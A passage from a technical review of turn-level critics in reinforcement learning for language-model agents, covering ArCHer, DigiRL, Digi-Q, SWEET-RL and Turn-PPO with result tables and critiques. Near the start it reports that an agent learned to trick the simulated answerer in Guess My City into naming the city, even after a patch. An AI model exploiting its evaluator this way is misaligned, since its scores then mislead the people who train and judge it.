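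On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 agent outperformed the much larger GPT-3.5, which was tested with two kinds of prompt. The comparison favours ArCHer. The online environment contained only 100 requests, so the agent was apparently trained and evaluated on the same ones. One of the two prompts also worked much worse on the available version of GPT-3.5 than on the older model it was written for.

The simulated answerer is another weakness. In Guess My City, the agent learned to trick it into naming the city, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace any answer that contained the name with a fixed refusal. The agent could still exploit the answerer after this change. In one sample dialogue, it repeats a garbled question about London, and the answerer first denies that the city is London, then says that it is. Returns in this game therefore reflect both good questioning and the ability to confuse the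 answerer.

### The claim of a hundredfold gain

The paper by Zhou and colleagues is best known for its claim that ArCHer needs about 100 times less data than PPO. That figure comes from Twenty Questions, where PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The claim covers "existing on-policy methods" in the preprint's abstract but "existing methods" in the conference version's. The experiment supports only the narrower wording, because CHAI and filtered cloning also reuse old data, and ArCHer's reported advantage over them is in final performance.

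ArCHer should need fewer samples than PPO, because it can train on the same stored turn many times, while PPO by design does not reuse old rollouts. The saving matters less in these games than it would on a slow website, since the simulated answerer makes rollouts quick to collect.

The ratio also depends on how Zhou and colleagues ran PPO. They used an existing implementation and found that it improved steadily on this task only with at least 1,024 rollouts per gradient step. The listed settings collect 2,048 rollouts per round. If a sample is a rollout, PPO's 100,000 samples are about 49 rounds of data collection, and ArCHer's 1,000 are about eight. Most of the hundredfold ratio therefore comes from batch size. The large batches reflect a real difficulty with noisy gradients, but a less noisy version of PPO might have needed much smaller ones.

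The listed settings also set PPO's discount γ and its λ to 0.95. If these apply to each token, as they usually do in token-level PPO, PPO has a very short horizon. For questions of about seven tokens, a reward five questions later keeps 17% of its weight in the objective, compared with 77% under ArCHer's discount of 0.95 per turn. With λ included, the sampled reward has a weight of about 3% in PPO's advantage. Setting both parameters to 1 for PPO, as Li and colleagues later advised, could have narrowed the gap.

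The threshold of −17 is also low. In the offline comparison, imitating all rollouts scored −16.8 on the same game without any RL. The online runs started from an actor that had imitated the same dataset, though possibly with less training. The hundredfold figure therefore describes the first small improvement and does not show how many samples each method would need to play well.

ArCHer's own rollout count is hard to reconcile with its listed settings. On Twenty Questions, the first 20 iterations train only the critic, and each collects 128 rollouts. The actor should therefore receive its first update after 2,560 rollouts, more than twice the number at which ArCHer is said to have passed −17. The figures are compatible only if the count excludes this initial phase or the run behind the learning curve used other settings.

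The learning curves show PPO improving very slowly, so none of this suggests that it was competitive in these experiments. The evidence supports a large reduction in rollouts on short questions with a 100-million-parameter actor, but the factor of 100 is specific to one game, one threshold and one implementation of PPO.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Zhou and colleagues varied the size of the replay buffer on Guess My City. Training was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 rollouts. Larger buffers made it more stable, until adding more data made no further difference. The researchers attribute the instability to overfitting, because the critic trains repeatedly on very few examples when the buffer is small.

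Another ArCHer experiment replaced the critic's bootstrapped targets with sampled returns. The critic learned faster at first but did not improve the actor reliably over the whole run. A sampled return reflects the actor that produced it, so this version kept only the rollouts of the three most recent actors. That left less data in the buffer, which may explain part of the result.

The token-level baseline greatly improved performance on Guess My City, where questions are longer and more varied than in the other games. This supports the expectation that a single weight per response becomes noisier as responses get longer. The baseline requires another GPT-2 model and 60 additional updates per iteration, and Zhou and colleagues consider it unnecessary for short responses.

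Using the asymmetric IQL loss with τ = 0.9 during online training sped up learning on Detective Game but made training less stable on Twenty Questions. The loss makes V overestimate the actor's average performance, so the advantages computed from V no longer give the actor's true gradient.

Replacing the RoBERTa critic with one built on GPT-2 made little difference on Twenty Questions. Learning was slightly slower at first and then followed the same curve. This matters for later work because most large language models have the same left-to-right design as GPT-2.

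Zhou and colleagues also replaced the GPT-2 actor with Mistral 7B, which is about 70 times larger. Mistral needed no initial imitation training and learned the ten-word version of Twenty Questions much faster than GPT-2. This shows that the training loop works with a larger actor. However, they compared ArCHer only with itself, on the easiest of the guessing games, so they did not test whether its advantage over PPO or CHAI persists at that size.

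### A later comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses an adapted version of ArCHer as a baseline on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In its task, a shopper mentions an item that may be ambiguous, and the agent can ask up to three questions or name an item. Each question subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score, a correct item adds 1, and a wrong item subtracts 1. All the RL methods started from the same fine-tuned model and included a penalty for moving away from it, which the original ArCHer objective lacks.

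Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, BACE, takes its critic from ArCHer but keeps the actor frozen. At each turn, the language model writes one question and one answer, and the agent uses whichever has the higher Q-value. The critic's target is the average of the one-step bootstrapped target and the sampled return. They report that BACE asked the optimal number of questions more consistently than ArCHer or GRPO, which has no critic.

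The result counts against the argument that a frozen actor limits improvement, but the task suits a frozen actor unusually well. The main decision is whether to ask or answer, and the two candidates always include one of each. In an open dialogue, CHAI's five samples may not cover the main options. BACE also had more help than ArCHer, because its prompt listed the items that were still possible and its critic received features computed from that list.

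The episodes were also short. About two-thirds of the 11,082 real training episodes required no question, and only 162 required exactly three. Most therefore ended after one turn, which left little credit to divide between turns.

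## Later turn-level critics trained on stored interactions

In ArCHer's offline tests, the same kind of critic gave the best result when the actor imitated stored turns and the worst when the actor followed the policy gradient. Later systems also train turn-level critics on stored rollouts, but they differ in how they use the critic's score to change what the agent writes.

### Four ways to use the score of a turn

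An agent can keep the actor frozen, sample several responses, and send the one with the highest critic score, as CHAI does. The actor can also learn to imitate stored turns, with high-advantage turns weighted more heavily or all other turns removed. With a Q-function, a trainer can also sample N new responses to a stored history and train the actor to imitate the best one. The trainer can also update the actor with a policy gradient weighted by the critic's advantage, as ArCHer does online.

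A wrong score does different amounts of damage in each case. Take the earlier example of a critic that overrates buying the first search result unopened, giving it an advantage of +0.20 instead of −0.40. Suppose this response makes up 5% of the actor's samples and of the stored turns, and no other response scores as high. If the actor learns its targets perfectly and nothing corrects the critic, the mistake spreads as follows:

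| Use of the score | How often the agent makes the mistake | Where the error persists |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 samples, frozen actor | 56% | Only in the critic |
| Imitate stored turns with weight exp(5A) | About 13% | In the actor |
| Imitate the best of 16 samples | 56% | In the actor |
| Policy gradient | Rises toward 100% with further updates | In the actor |

The 56% is the chance that at least one of 16 samples contains the mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Weighted imitation does less harm because it gives a turn with an advantage of +0.20 a weight of only 2.7, compared with about 1 for an average turn.

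If the critic instead underrates a good response, ranking and imitation mostly leave it unused. The policy gradient lowers its probability, and the probability it loses may not go to a better response.

All four uses require the critic to compare responses to the same history, which is harder than predicting how a rollout will end. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Outcomes to Steps* that a PPO critic's rankings of alternative actions were close to chance for decisions far from the end of a task.

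### Ranking with a frozen actor

Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, applied ranking to web agents built on vision-language models (VLMs), which take screenshots as well as text. At each turn, the frozen actor proposes three actions. Another frozen VLM turns the task, the state and each action into numerical features, and a small network with about 11 million parameters predicts Q from them. The network is trained on stored episodes with implicit Q-learning (IQL). The method was tested on the updated version of WebVoyager, which has 590 tasks on live websites.

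| Actor | Success with one proposal | Random choice of three | Highest Q of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The random choices show that extra proposals alone do not explain the gains. But a strong general model can do nearly as well as the trained critic. When GPT-4.1 chose among the 7B model's proposals, the success rate was 54.3%, though the cost per task was higher.

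Biré and colleagues examined a flight search that the 7B agent consistently failed, using a successful GPT-4.1 run as the standard. The actor's proposals lacked the correct action in about half of the steps, and they conclude that these proposals are the main limit. But the critic also did badly. It picked the correct action in 13.6% of steps and missed an available one in 36.2%, so it chose correctly in only 27% of the steps where the correct action was available. Choosing at random among three proposals would succeed about a third of the time if only one was correct. Because the agent consistently fails this task, the 27% figure is weak evidence of the critic's average accuracy.

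### DigiRL: a filter on stored turns

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter VLM to operate Android phones. At each turn, the actor receives the instruction and recent screenshots and writes a command, such as a tap at given coordinates or a string to type. The instructions come from the Android in the Wild dataset, which has one set of general tasks and one of web shopping tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro judges whether the agent has completed the task, and the reward is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't.

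DigiRL has two critics, both small networks on frozen image and text features. The instruction-level critic receives only the instruction c and predicts how likely the actor is to succeed. The step-level critic also receives the current state s. The target for both is the final reward r of the stored rollout, a Monte Carlo target, and the loss is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no prediction:

$$L = -\big[r\log V + (1-r)\log(1-V)\big]$$

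The instruction-level critic is used to rank rollouts by r − V(c) and select which ones to learn from. A success scores 0.9 on a task with a predicted success rate of 0.1, but only 0.1 on a task with a predicted rate of 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on successes at tasks the actor usually fails.

The step-level critic then selects individual turns. For turn h of a rollout with horizon H and a single final reward, the advantage is

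$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h} r + \big(1-\lambda^{H-h} r\big)\big(V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)\big)$$

The actor imitates the turn if A_h is greater than 1/H. In a failed rollout, r is 0 and only the change in value remains. With a horizon of ten turns, the threshold is 0.1, so the filter would keep the search from the shopping episode (+0.2) and drop the other two turns. In a successful rollout, the first term dominates near the end, and the critic has more influence on the early turns.

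If this critic scores a turn wrongly, the actor may learn to copy a bad turn or fail to learn a good one. As in offline ArCHer, the critic scores only stored responses, so its errors on untried responses can't affect the actor, but it also can't be used to find responses better than the stored ones.

The baseline was filtered behaviour cloning. In the offline setting, both methods used about 1,500 stored rollouts. In the other setting, they started with about 500 and collected another 1,000 during training.

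| Method | General tasks, test | Web shopping, test |
|---|---|---|
| Initial actor | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Filtered cloning, offline | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Filtered cloning, with new rollouts | 61.5% | 57.8% |
| DigiRL, with new rollouts | 71.9% | 67.2% |

The offline evidence for the critic is mixed. DigiRL tied with behavior cloning on the shopping test instructions and scored about five points lower on the training instructions of both task sets. It led in every comparison once it could collect new rollouts, though these results are averages of only two runs on 96 instructions.

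Of the web shopping ablations, removing step-level advantages isolates the turn-level critic most directly. Bai and colleagues estimate the critic's contribution at about 12%. They report a similar benefit from training the critic with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The hard filter performed about as well as the best exponential weighting they found after extensive tuning.

### Digi-Q: imitating the best of 16

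DigiRL's critic assigns values to states, not actions, so it can score a tap only after the phone has responded. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained a Q-function for the same tasks, and this function can also score taps that the agent never made.

A Q-function for phone control can have low prediction error while ignoring the action, because the screen alone often shows how well a task is going. Q then reduces to V, and every candidate action gets the same score. To prevent this, Digi-Q first fine-tunes a VLM to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. The labels come from comparing the stored screenshots before and after each action, so they require no human annotation.

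The trainer then freezes the VLM and adds a small network that predicts Q from the VLM's features of the state and action. The targets and squared-error losses are the same as in ArCHer. TD updates only about 1% of the critic's parameters, which takes less compute and is more stable than training a whole VLM with TD.

To update the actor, a fixed copy of the policy that imitates the data proposes 16 actions for each stored state. The actor learns to imitate the action with the highest Q, if its Q exceeds V. Keeping the proposal policy fixed limits the effect of errors. In the earlier example, the probability of the mistaken purchase would rise from 5% to 56% and no further. If the improved actor proposed the next 16 actions, nearly every set would contain the mistake.

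Digi-Q was trained on 1,008 stored rollouts for the general tasks and 1,296 for web shopping, with no further interaction. It reached 71.2% on the general test and 58.0% on web shopping, compared with 59.0% and 47.6% for DigiRL trained on stored data. It roughly matched DigiRL trained with new rollouts, which scored 74.5% and 57.3%. DigiRL's web shopping score here is about ten points lower than in the DigiRL paper. Bai and colleagues warn that some shopping sites had begun to block agents, so scores are comparable only within each paper.

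They varied the critic and the actor update separately on the web shopping test:

| Critic | Actor update | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TD, fine-tuned VLM features | Best of 16 | 58.0% |
| TD, features from the older BLIP-2 and BERT models | Best of 16 | 47.6% |
| Monte Carlo targets | Best of 16 | 37.5% |
| TD, VLM features without fine-tuning | Best of 16 | 31.9% |
| TD, fine-tuned VLM features | REINFORCE | 37.5% |
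| TD, fine-tuned VLM features | Advantage-weighted regression | 19.4% |
| None (policy that collected the data) | None | 25.0% |

With the older features, which resemble DigiRL's, Digi-Q scored the same as offline DigiRL. The combination of TD and best-of-16 imitation therefore seems to need a critic that represents actions well. Success also rose steadily as the number of candidates, N, went from 1 to 16. In *Best-of-Q*, by contrast, raising N from three to five or eight brought no gain, partly because the actor padded its longer lists with actions such as refreshing the page.

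The comparison of three actor updates with the same critic is the most direct evidence on how to use a critic's scores. Best-of-16 imitation won by 20 points while staying fairly close to the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actor's token probabilities had moved from the data, was 3.3 for best-of-16, 2.8 for advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and 7.2 for REINFORCE. Bai and colleagues suspect that REINFORCE was unstable because it pushed the actor away from low-scoring actions.

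The AWR result is less convincing evidence against weighted imitation. AWR scored well below filtered cloning, which reached 43.8% on the same task without a critic. This is probably because soft weights still make the actor copy many turns from failed rollouts, and the policy that collected the data failed often. A sharper weighting might have done better, as DigiRL's filter did. ArCHer's offline test produced the opposite order, with AWR first and REINFORCE last. The only finding common to both experiments is that the plain policy gradient was not the best use of a critic trained on stored data.

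### SWEET-RL: a critic that reads the solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark with two tasks in which an agent must find out what a person wants. In the programming task, the agent receives a short description of a Python function and can ask about the missing details for up to ten rounds. Another language model plays the user and answers from a reference solution that the agent cannot see. The agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden tests. In the design task, the agent writes a web page, and the simulated user describes how it differs from a reference page.

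The critic receives the conversation, the agent's response and the reference solution c. Instead of predicting a value, it gives an advantage directly. For programming, it is a copy of the language model with parameters θ, and its score for a response of L tokens is

$$A_\theta(h,a,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^i\mid h,a^{<i},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^i\mid h,a^{<i},c)}$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the initial model. A response gets a high score if training has made it more probable given the solution.

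The training target is a preference between two stored rollouts of the same task. The trainer labels the one with the higher reward as the winner and minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which is standard for learning from preferences:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta^{\text{winner}} - \beta\sum_t A_\theta^{\text{loser}}\Big)$$

σ converts the difference into a probability, and β sets the scale of the difference. Sums of advantages can replace rewards because a rollout's return equals the value at its start, plus the advantages of its turns, plus the effect of chance in the user's replies. The starting value is the same for both rollouts, so it cancels.

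This loss does not directly indicate which turn decided the outcome, because its gradient with respect to the advantage is the same for every turn of the winning rollout, including the bad ones. The critic can learn to distinguish good turns from bad ones only by generalizing over many pairs, in which useful questions appear more often in the winning rollouts.

To update the actor, the trainer samples 16 responses to each stored conversation and ranks them by the critic's score. It picks one at random from the top half and one from the bottom half, then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the first more probable relative to the second. The method ranks responses as Digi-Q does and, like a policy gradient, can also lower the probability of those that score poorly. Only the order of the scores matters, so one inflated score has limited influence, but a good response ranked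 in the bottom half can become less probable.

For the programming task, the stored data were 15,000 conversations by Llama-3.1-8B, which was also the initial actor. The main baseline, multi-turn DPO, applies the preference loss to whole rollouts without a critic.

| Method | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Initial actor | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful rollouts | 28.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% |
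| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic predicts from a regression head | 36.2% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, score not divided by response length | 3.6% |

Without the reference solution, training with the critic produced a worse actor than multi-turn DPO, which has no critic. The main comparison therefore tests extra information as well as credit assignment. But access to the solution was not enough. When a frozen actor sampled several responses per turn, a critic that predicted success from the same solution picked worse ones than SWEET-RL's critic did. An untrained language model with access to the solution also brought only limited gains, because the length and format of responses easily misled it.

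In the last row, the actor wrote shorter and shorter responses until it collapsed. SWEET-RL also needs a fair amount of data, and with 3,000 training samples it did worse than multi-turn DPO. On the design task, SWEET-RL's pages were closer to the reference than GPT-4o's in 48.2% of cases, compared with 42.8% for multi-turn DPO.

### Why the critic may have information the actor lacks

The trainer discards the critic after training, so the finished agent doesn't need the critic's inputs. Giving the critic extra information can still bias training, depending on when that information becomes fixed.

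Suppose the trainer draws the reference solution c before the conversation starts. The actor chooses its response a from the history h alone, so this choice carries no further information about c. Averaging over the solutions that are consistent with the history then gives the ordinary action value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\mid h}\big[Q(h,a,c)\big] = Q(h,a)$$

With an exact critic, the expected policy gradient is therefore the same with or without c. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient stays unbiased for any extra signal that depends on the environment's state. The benefit of c is that the critic can evaluate a response without first having to infer what the user wants.

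*Le Critique* (2026) points out that the baseline's inputs cannot include information from later in the same rollout. If the baseline in the shopping episode were given the final reward of 0, it would predict 0 at every turn. Every advantage would then be 0, and the actor would learn nothing from the failure.

The guarantee for the policy gradient does not extend to methods that rank responses. Suppose a function should return either None or zero for an empty list, with equal probability, and the actor can guess or ask. A correct guess always succeeds, a wrong one always fails, and asking succeeds 90% of the time. Guessing succeeds in only half of tasks on average, so a policy gradient favours asking. But a critic that sees the solution ranks the correct guess first in every task. Best-of-N imitation would then teach the actor to guess, even though it cannot know which guess is correct.

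SWEET-RL's random choice from each half reduces this effect but does not remove it. If six of the 16 candidates ask a question, five guess correctly and five guess wrongly, the top half contains the five correct guesses and three questions, and the bottom half contains the other three questions and the five wrong guesses. Questions are equally common in both halves, so the update doesn't favor asking. Lucky guesses are probably rarer in ColBench, where a function can have many missing details, and the ablation shows that the solution helped overall.

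The approach also assumes that every training task has a reference and that the reference is a fair guide to the reward. This holds for ColBench because its designers built the tasks around reference solutions. The assumption is harder to meet for open-ended tasks on live websites, or where a critic might score a valid solution too low because it differs from the reference. Overfitting is another risk. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a critic given the answers to mathematics problems predicted rewards better and sped up training, but the actor's score on a separate competition test peaked earlier.

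### Off-policy critics in 2026

Researchers have continued to train turn-level Q-functions on stored interactions, mostly with fairly small models. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu et al., 2026) uses models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, STEP-HRL, replaces the full history with a list of completed subtasks and a short summary of recent progress. The critic learns Q and V with IQL, and the actor learns with AWR.

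With Mistral-7B, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 75% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method. The critic may not account for most of this lead. Zhen and colleagues report that imitating expert demonstrations in their format was already enough to beat the baselines, although removing the RL stage lowered performance on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

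*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the critic's numerical evaluation with text. The critic predicts a summary of what will happen after a response and uses several such predictions to write a critique. It learns from single stored turns by a form of bootstrapping, in which the target summary combines the observed next step with the critic's own summary of what follows. The language model then uses the critique to rewrite its response, and the actor learns to imitate the revision, which need not be among the original samples. A persuasive but wrong critique would teach the actor a worse response.

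These methods remain outside the mainstream. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes RL for language models as overwhelmingly on-policy and calls actor-critic methods with off-policy critics "unexplored for LLMs". That overlooks ArCHer and Digi-Q, but large-scale examples are scarce. The survey notes that fresh samples from a language model are relatively easy to generate, which weakens the case for reusing old ones, except where agents must wait for websites or people.

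The largest actor that any of these systems trained is Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. SWEET-RL used conversations from the 8B model to raise the 70B model's success rate on the programming task from 35.0% to 45.6%, while multi-turn DPO reached 41.8%. *Best-of-Q* ranked proposals from the stronger GPT-4.1 but did not train it. None of these papers reports training a current frontier model with an off-policy turn-level critic, and the developers of such models disclose too little about their training to show whether they use one.

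## Turn-level advantages in PPO

Turn-PPO is a version of PPO whose critic estimates one value per turn and whose actor update treats each response as a single action. Li and colleagues introduced it in December 2025. Unlike ArCHer and Digi-Q, it discards its rollouts after each round of training, so the critic only evaluates responses that a very recent version of the actor sent to the environment.

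### How Turn-PPO works

The state is the history up to the latest observation, and the critic is a pretrained language model with an extra output for its value. One round of training has four steps:

1. The actor completes a batch of rollouts, 256 for WebShop or 512 for Sokoban.
2. The critic gives one value for each turn.
3. GAE runs backwards over the turns and gives each response one advantage.
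4. The trainer splits the batch into four parts and updates the models once on each part.

The critic's loss is the squared difference between its predicted value and the discounted return that followed the turn in the rollout. That return is a Monte Carlo target, so ArCHer's theorem about bootstrapped critics does not apply.

For one rollout of N turns, in which the agent wrote L tokens, the actor maximizes

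$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min\big(\rho_n A_n,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_n,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_n\big), \qquad \rho_n=\prod_i \rho_{n,i}$$

Here A_n is the advantage of turn n, and ρ_{n,i} is the usual PPO ratio for the i-th token of the response in that turn. The ratio for the whole response, ρ_n, is the product of its token ratios. Turn-PPO takes as much compute as token-level PPO because the models process the same text in both.

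### Credit for the polyester shirt

In the shopping episode, the agent makes its mistake in the second turn by opening the polyester shirt. GRPO, token-level PPO and Turn-PPO each assign credit differently.

GRPO samples several rollouts of the same task and compares their rewards. If half of them succeed, the rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and every token in a failed rollout gets an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Token-level PPO with γ = λ = 1 gives each token an advantage equal to the final reward minus the critic's value just before that token. Turn-PPO gives the whole response a single advantage, which is −0.68 with the settings that Li and colleagues recommend, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. This is the turn's TD error plus γλ times the next turn's TD error, or −0.502 + 0.891 × (−0.2).

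| Token in the second response | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | −1 | −0.70 | −0.68 |
| First token after the list of cotton shirts | −1 | −0.72 | −0.68 |
| First token after the choice of the polyester shirt | −1 | −0.27 | −0.68 |

GRPO's advantage is larger in magnitude because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the differences between turns matter more than the size. GRPO also assigns −1 to the search and the purchase, while Turn-PPO assigns them −0.41 and −0.20. Turn-PPO therefore puts most of the penalty on the turn with the mistake, although it still penalizes the good search in this rollout.

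Token-level PPO and Turn-PPO give nearly the same advantage at the first token. After the mistake, token-level PPO reduces the penalty, but Turn-PPO does not. Turn-PPO can improve on token-level PPO only if the critic's values within a response are unreliable or if Turn-PPO's other changes help.

### One probability ratio per response

One of those changes is that Turn-PPO clips the probability ratio of the whole response instead of each token's ratio. Suppose an update makes each token of a 300-token response 0.1% more likely. Each increase is far below the usual 20% limit, so token-level PPO clips nothing. The ratio for the whole response is 1.001³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.35, which exceeds the limit of 1.2. If the response has a positive advantage, Turn-PPO stops learning from all 300 tokens until the ratio falls below the limit. This length is realistic, since the WebShop prompt includes an instruction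 to use at most 300 tokens per response.

The limit becomes stricter as responses get longer. A 10-token response reaches it when its tokens become 1.8% more likely on average, and a 300-token response reaches it at 0.06%. Changes within a response can cancel. If one token becomes twice as likely and another half as likely, the product of their ratios is still 1, so Turn-PPO clips neither.

Response-level ratios can sometimes produce larger updates than token-level ratios, because PPO does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative. Suppose a 300-token response has a negative advantage, but updates on other data have made each of its tokens 0.5% more likely. Its response-level ratio is then about 4.5, so the update lowers the response's probability with about 4.5 times the normal weight, compared with 1.005 times under token-level ratios.

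Li and colleagues report that Turn-PPO clips much more often than token-level PPO on Sokoban. They see this as a benefit, because clipping stops the actor from learning from turns on which the policy has shifted too far. The example above suggests a less favourable explanation, since a long response can exceed the limit even when the policy has barely changed. Each sampled turn that is clipped also contributes nothing to that update.

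Li and colleagues mention that a trainer can replace the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios. In the first example, the mean is 1.001, far from the limit. They do not say which version they used for their results, but the high clipping rate suggests it was the product.

### Results on WebShop and Sokoban

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. They ran Qwen3 with and without its long reasoning mode. The highest possible WebShop score is 1. Sokoban subtracts a small penalty for each move and gives a reward for solving the puzzle.

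| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO has the highest score in every row. In the two settings where GRPO finished, Turn-PPO led it by 0.02 to 0.03, while token-level PPO was 0.01 better than GRPO in one and 0.01 worse in the other. Li and colleagues' claim that both PPO methods substantially outperform GRPO is therefore true only in the settings where GRPO crashed.

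The paper doesn't report error ranges or the number of training seeds, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily come from chance. The Sokoban gains over token-level PPO, 19% for the 3B model and 29% for the 7B model, are harder to dismiss, but they may also rest on single runs.

On WebShop, the reasoning mode affected scores far more than the algorithm did. Turning off Qwen3's long reasoning raised Turn-PPO's score from 0.55 to 0.80. Better credit assignment may also have little to improve on WebShop, because the prompt tells the agent to search at most twice, to select the size and colour before buying, and to buy the first product on the page if fewer than three actions remain. In one published rollout, a Qwen2.5 agent searches, opens the first result, selects a size and a colour, and buys the hoodie for a reward of 0.8.

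### Attempts to rescue GRPO

Li and colleagues tried three changes to GRPO on WebShop with Qwen3's reasoning mode, where it crashed most often:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** When the rewards in a group are almost equal, this division turns tiny differences into large advantages. Removing it did not prevent the crash.
- **No penalty for moving away from the initial model.** This had little effect.
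- **More questions per batch, with fewer rollouts of each.** This delayed the crash slightly.

They conclude that GRPO shouldn't be applied to multi-turn tasks at all, because it gives every turn the same advantage and its estimates are noisy. Together, they say, these flaws could make the actor train too much on easy turns.

The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and some of the results fit it poorly. With Qwen3's reasoning turned off, GRPO still used a uniform advantage, but it reached 0.78 without crashing. Using fewer rollouts per question should make each advantage noisier, yet it delayed the crash. The long reasoning mode itself seems to be an important part of the cause.

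The paper describes a version of GRPO with one probability ratio per response but reports no results for it. If that version also trained stably, the critic could not be the whole reason for Turn-PPO's stability.

### The training recipe

Li and colleagues tuned PPO in the same difficult WebShop setting and recommend the following:

- **Learning rates:** the critic's should be 5 to 10 times the actor's. They used 0.00001 for the critic and 0.000001 for the actor. Training was very sensitive to both, and small changes could make a run fail.
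- **Rollouts per question:** one, so that the batch covers as many questions as possible. They think this variety helps the critic generalize.
- **Reuse of data:** several updates on small parts of the batch work better than repeated passes over the whole batch.
- **GAE settings:** γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, both counted in turns.

PPO can use a single rollout per question because its critic supplies the baseline. On WebShop, a PPO batch contained 256 different requests, while a GRPO batch of the same size contained 16. Any difference in results between the two methods could therefore come partly from the variety of requests.

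On Sokoban, Li and colleagues departed from their own advice by using 16 rollouts of each puzzle for both PPO and GRPO. This makes the comparison fairer and rules out variety as the reason that GRPO's training collapsed and PPO's did not. It also means that Turn-PPO's largest gains came without one of the four parts of the recipe.

### Several changes at once

Turn-PPO differs from token-level PPO in more than its critic. It trains the critic at different positions, gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, and clips whole responses. It also allows γ and λ below 1, while Li and colleagues fix both at 1 for token-level PPO. Any of these differences could have produced the gain on Sokoban.

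The discount alone can change what an agent learns. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model without a critic to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a reply of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. With γ = 0.9 per turn, a correct sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the start of the game and a correct tenth guess is worth 0.39. The agent learned binary search, which needs at most six guesses. With γ = 0.999, correct sixth and tenth guesses are worth 0.995 and 0.991, and in the published example the agent repeated an earlier guess and used all ten guesses without finding the number.

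The effect of γ = 0.99 in Turn-PPO is probably much smaller, but λ = 0.9 also reduces the noise in its advantages. A cleaner test would set γ = λ = 1 and clip by token in both methods. The remaining difference would come from the critic and how its values become advantages.

### GEM: a turn-level critic against a batch average

GEM is a collection of simulated tasks for training language agents. Liu and colleagues used eight of them to compare GRPO, turn-level PPO, plain REINFORCE, and REINFORCE with return batch normalization (ReBN) on Qwen3 base models. The tasks included single-turn puzzles, language games, and questions that the agent could answer using a search engine or Python.

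ReBN has no critic. It takes the return G from every turn in the batch and computes

$$A = \frac{G - \text{mean of all returns}}{\text{standard deviation of all returns}}$$

ReBN's baseline is one number for the whole batch, so it doesn't depend on the state. In the failed shopping episode, all three turns have a return of 0 and get the same negative advantage. ReBN gives turns different advantages only if their returns differ, which happens when the environment gives intermediate rewards or when γ is below 1.

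Turn-level PPO reached the highest return on Sudoku, the long, complex game where one would expect a critic to help most. It performed poorly on Minesweeper, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that accurate critics are hard to learn reliably. They judge ReBN better than or comparable to PPO and GRPO on all eight tasks. By that assessment, PPO's lead on Sudoku was small, and a learned critic over turns did not consistently outperform a simple average.

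GRPO did well on the single-turn puzzles but fell behind on Sudoku and the number game, which give rewards during play. This fits the view that using one advantage for a whole rollout wastes information. But GEM has no token-level PPO baseline, so its results can't be used to judge whether turns are a better unit than tokens. Li and colleagues cite GEM as concurrent evidence that turn-level PPO typically performs better, but its results support that claim at most for the comparison with GRPO.

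### ST-PPO: turn-level ratios with a token-level critic

Several methods are described as "turn-level" but change different parts of PPO. For example, *ST-PPO* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) uses the name Turn-PPO for a variant that keeps the token-level critic and changes only the probability ratio.

| Method | Critic's values | Advantage | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level PPO | One per token | One per token | One per token |
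| Turn-PPO | One per turn | One per turn | Product over the response |
| PPO in GEM | One per turn | One per turn | Apparently one per token |
| Turn-level variant in ST-PPO | One per token | One per token, averaged by the update | Geometric mean over the response |

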